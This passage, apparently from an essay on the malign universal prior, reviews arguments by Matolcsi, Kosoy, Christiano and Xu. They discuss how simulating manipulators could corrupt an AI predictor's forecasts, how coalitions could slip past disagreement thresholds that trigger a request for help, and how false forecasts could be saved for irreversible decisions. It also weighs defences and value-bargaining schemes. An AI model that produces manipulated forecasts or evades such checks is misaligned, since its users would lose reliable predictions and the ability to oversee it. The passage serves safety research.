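Manipulators may also push in the same direction without coordinating. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines humans in a border dispute with aliens. They ask a superintelligent predictor, the Oracle, whether their president will approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and if they give in. The ordinary evidence favours war. But the Oracle, like the summoned being in Kosoy's allegory, concludes that it is probably in a simulation run by manipulators, and that more of them share the aliens' values than human values. It therefore expects the manipulators to show it an approving president if the humans give in, and predicts that the president will approve in that case.

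The Oracle only had to estimate which way possible manipulators lean on average, without identifying a particular one. If their values are spread evenly, there is no average lean to exploit on most questions. Matolcsi points out one exception. All possible simulators would like the user to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators value and serves those values.

Rivalry among the manipulators doesn't protect the user on that question, because manipulators who couldn't agree on how to divide a universe might still all favour leaving the division to such an AI. They could still disagree about how it should weigh their claims.

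### Which defences depend on rivalry

Manipulators gain little weight by joining forces. Ten equal manipulators together have ten times the weight of one, a gain of only 3.3 bits. A defence that gives the intended model 40 extra bits therefore works almost as well against a coalition as against one manipulator.

Kosoy suggested a defence of this kind in the comments on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. The predictor could refer to its own source code, and perhaps to a ready-made model of physics, without adding much to program length. Programs that look for where in the world this code is running would then be much shorter. Most manipulators' programs would shrink less, because they start from a different universe.

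Coordination does more damage to defences that rely on disagreement. Suppose the predictor stops and requests help whenever programs with more than 1% of the weight disagree with the rest. The two opposed manipulators would trigger this rule immediately. If they form a coalition at full effort, only the intended model disagrees, and its 0.5% of the weight is too little to trigger the rule. At a twentieth of full effort, the coalition leaves the intended model with 9%, which triggers the rule again, so manipulators who know about the threshold can't save as many resources.

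A lower threshold would catch more coalitions, but Kosoy warns in the discussion of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that an AI that pauses at every tiny conflict would pause constantly. Christiano adds that even a threshold of one part in a billion is useless unless the honest program is within about 30 bits of the manipulators' programs.

Feedback works better against manipulators who form a coalition than against rivals. If two rivals make opposite forecasts, one will be right and keep its full weight whatever the outcome. A coalition that makes a false forecast loses all its members' programs at once, which leaves the intended model in control of the predictions. A coalition would therefore save its false forecasts for decisions that can't be reversed or that never produce feedback.

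### Choosing the prior at random

Xu's idea of hiding the choice of programming language, in effect a randomised prior, relies on each civilisation deciding that an attempt isn't worthwhile.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible languages, each of which would give a different civilisation control of the forecast, and that trying to gain control uses resources worth 1% as much as control itself. A civilisation acting alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the favoured one, so its expected gain is 0.1% of the value of control. That is less than the attempt would use, so no civilisation tries.

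Xu doesn't explain how acausal coordination would defeat this defence. One way would be for all 1,000 civilisations to target the same user and send the same forecast. Whichever language the user draws, the civilisation it favours would then be working for the coalition.

This doesn't help if the members divide control, because each still expects 0.1%. But if their compromise produces a decision worth 5% of full control to each of them, every member gains 4%. The randomised prior would therefore fail against civilisations whose goals overlap enough, but could still deter those that want entirely different things. It also works if the civilisations can't reproduce the user's data without simulating the history that selected the language.

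### Refusing to use the predictor

Users could also coordinate. If human reasoning about the universal prior is evidence of how others reason, as Xu suggests, then civilisations elsewhere may join humans in deciding that the prior is too dangerous to use. Nobody would then have a reason to manipulate it, because no decisions would depend on it.

This symmetry breaks if some civilisations don't notice the danger or can't coordinate to avoid it. Xu's example is a universe with so much computing power that its inhabitants could start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone discovered it. Manipulators would then have a target, no matter how many other civilisations refused to use the prior.

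Civilisations that notice the danger may still have a reason to use the predictor. Suppose an honest predictor is worth 10 to a user and a corrupted one would mean a loss of 90. Using it is worthwhile if the chance of corruption is below 10%. If everyone else refuses to use it, manipulators have nothing to gain and that chance is close to zero, so the user should use it. But other users can reason the same way, which gives manipulators a reason to return. To keep refusing, users would have to treat their own choices as evidence of what other users will choose, just as manipulators might do to keep their bargain.

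A single user can still avoid this kind of manipulation by refusing to use the predictor, even if others keep using it. That user loses the forecasts but doesn't have to trust anyone in another universe.

### Ignoring the manipulators

A user who wants to keep the predictor could adopt a policy of never doing what manipulators want. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one participant argued that manipulators won't try to invade a prior if they expect its user to ignore them. As with refusing unfair demands, this policy deters only those who can predict it.

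Another participant replied that the user may not be able to recognise an attack. An agent with a corrupted prior has a model of the world that starts predicting that most available actions will end in disaster, and nothing labels the hypotheses behind those predictions as malign. The agent needs beliefs to choose an action, and its suspicion that manipulators have corrupted those beliefs is itself a belief.

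Following causal decision theory doesn't reliably protect a user. A third participant imagined a user who thinks that 99.9% of its copies are in simulations whose owners reward obedience, and who therefore has an ordinary causal reason to obey. Wyeth answered that the user would discover its mistake when the promised rewards failed to arrive, though threats might stay credible for longer because a user who gives in never finds out whether they were real. The participant objected that this discovery might come too late, since the user might have to hand over all its power before any reward was due.

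Matolcsi proposes that the user ask the predictor for an answer that weights each possible situation by the importance of the decision. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated Oracles for every real one. If each counts equally, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the simulators' answer. But a real decision could settle the fate of many planets, while a simulated one affects only the resources that the simulators have set aside for it. If the real decision matters a million times as much, weighting by importance gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the honest answer. If ten coordinated manipulators together ran ten times as many simulations, the odds would still be 100 to 1 in favour of the honest answer.

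This works only if the user measures importance correctly. *Some problems with making induction benign* describes manipulators who build real copies of Earth, or "zoos", instead of simulations. They could give each copy access to a worthless region of space that the user's measure treats as valuable. Kosoy replied that nobody would need to define importance by hand if the AI already had the right goals. But if the AI has to learn its goals by observing a person, manipulators who corrupt its predictions about that person can corrupt its goals too.

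In the discussion of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano wrote that ruling out malign hypotheses would basically require "a decision-theoretic approach". Kosoy said that the attack resembles acausal bargaining between the AI and the manipulator, and asked whether Christiano meant a decision theory that blocks such bargaining.

He had in mind something broader, an agent that chooses actions by their expected effect on what it values and uses the universal prior only to work out how its decisions are connected to those things. Manipulators might still dominate its predictions about its own experiences, but those predictions would no longer determine what it does. Christiano thought the attack would return if the agent's values were themselves defined by induction from its experiences, for example by learning from a human.

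Changing the agent's decision theory is not enough if the agent still has to learn its goals from forecasts that manipulators can corrupt. Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, removes the rules that connect a hypothesis about physics to the agent's observations, and manipulators gain much of their advantage from needing shorter rules. Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one couldn't. Christiano agreed that the approach removes one advantage, but doubted that it would bring the honest program within 30 bits.

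### Could the user's own values get a share?

A "hail mary" is a desperate long pass in American football. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) uses the name for a fallback way to give a superintelligent AI acceptable values when the best methods are too difficult. Xu attributes a version involving the universal prior to Christiano. In this version, a desperate civilisation could use the prior to construct a utility function (a complete specification of goals) and let it control the entire future.

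Manipulators would care a lot about this decision, so the goals would probably come from some simulated universe. Xu suggests that these goals might include a fraction of human values if the arguments for acausal trade and "value handshakes" (agents merging their goals) are correct. A commenter objected that the plan doesn't favour agents that trade acausally over those that don't, and Xu agreed that this was a separate observation. The civilisation gets a share only if the winning manipulators have a reason to include it.

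The civilisation can offer to try the hail mary in exchange for concessions from the manipulators. Suppose neither side gets anything from the civilisation's universe unless the civilisation makes the attempt. If both sides value shares of that universe in proportion to size, the Nash bargaining solution would give each side half. But a civilisation that otherwise expects nothing would accept 1%, so it can't credibly hold out for half unless it has committed to doing so in a way that the manipulators can foresee.

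Luckier civilisations with similar values could also contribute on behalf of a civilisation that lost control of its future. For example, humans who kept control in some universes might promote the compromise values there, in return for a share in universes where humans failed. That share could be very small. If the coalition divides value by weight, and its other members together have a million times the weight of all human-like civilisations, human values get about a millionth, or 100,000 galaxies out of 100 billion. This might delight someone who wants a good future for a few trillion people, but someone who wants as many happy people as possible would have lost almost everything.

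A desperate civilisation may also judge the terms poorly. *Some problems with making induction benign* warns that acausal trade can be a bad idea for anyone who doesn't yet know which resources they value. A civilisation that uses the prior to choose its goals may be in this position.

The user's prior could also mislead it about what a fair trade is. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes the manipulators' attack as a bad trade, in which the user gives up its whole universe for a small share of one that its prior overrates. If the prior overrates a universe of equal size by 10 bits, a factor of about a thousand, the user would consider it fair to give up its own universe for about a thousandth of the other.

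Some people might welcome the compromise values even if their own values got no special weight. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argued that anyone who wants the right values should learn what agents in many universes value and move towards that. Xu accepted that this could be an advantage for moral realists, who believe that moral questions have objectively correct answers. But the compromise would favour civilisations that come from simple universes and choose to interfere in other people's decisions, and neither trait is much evidence of good moral judgement.
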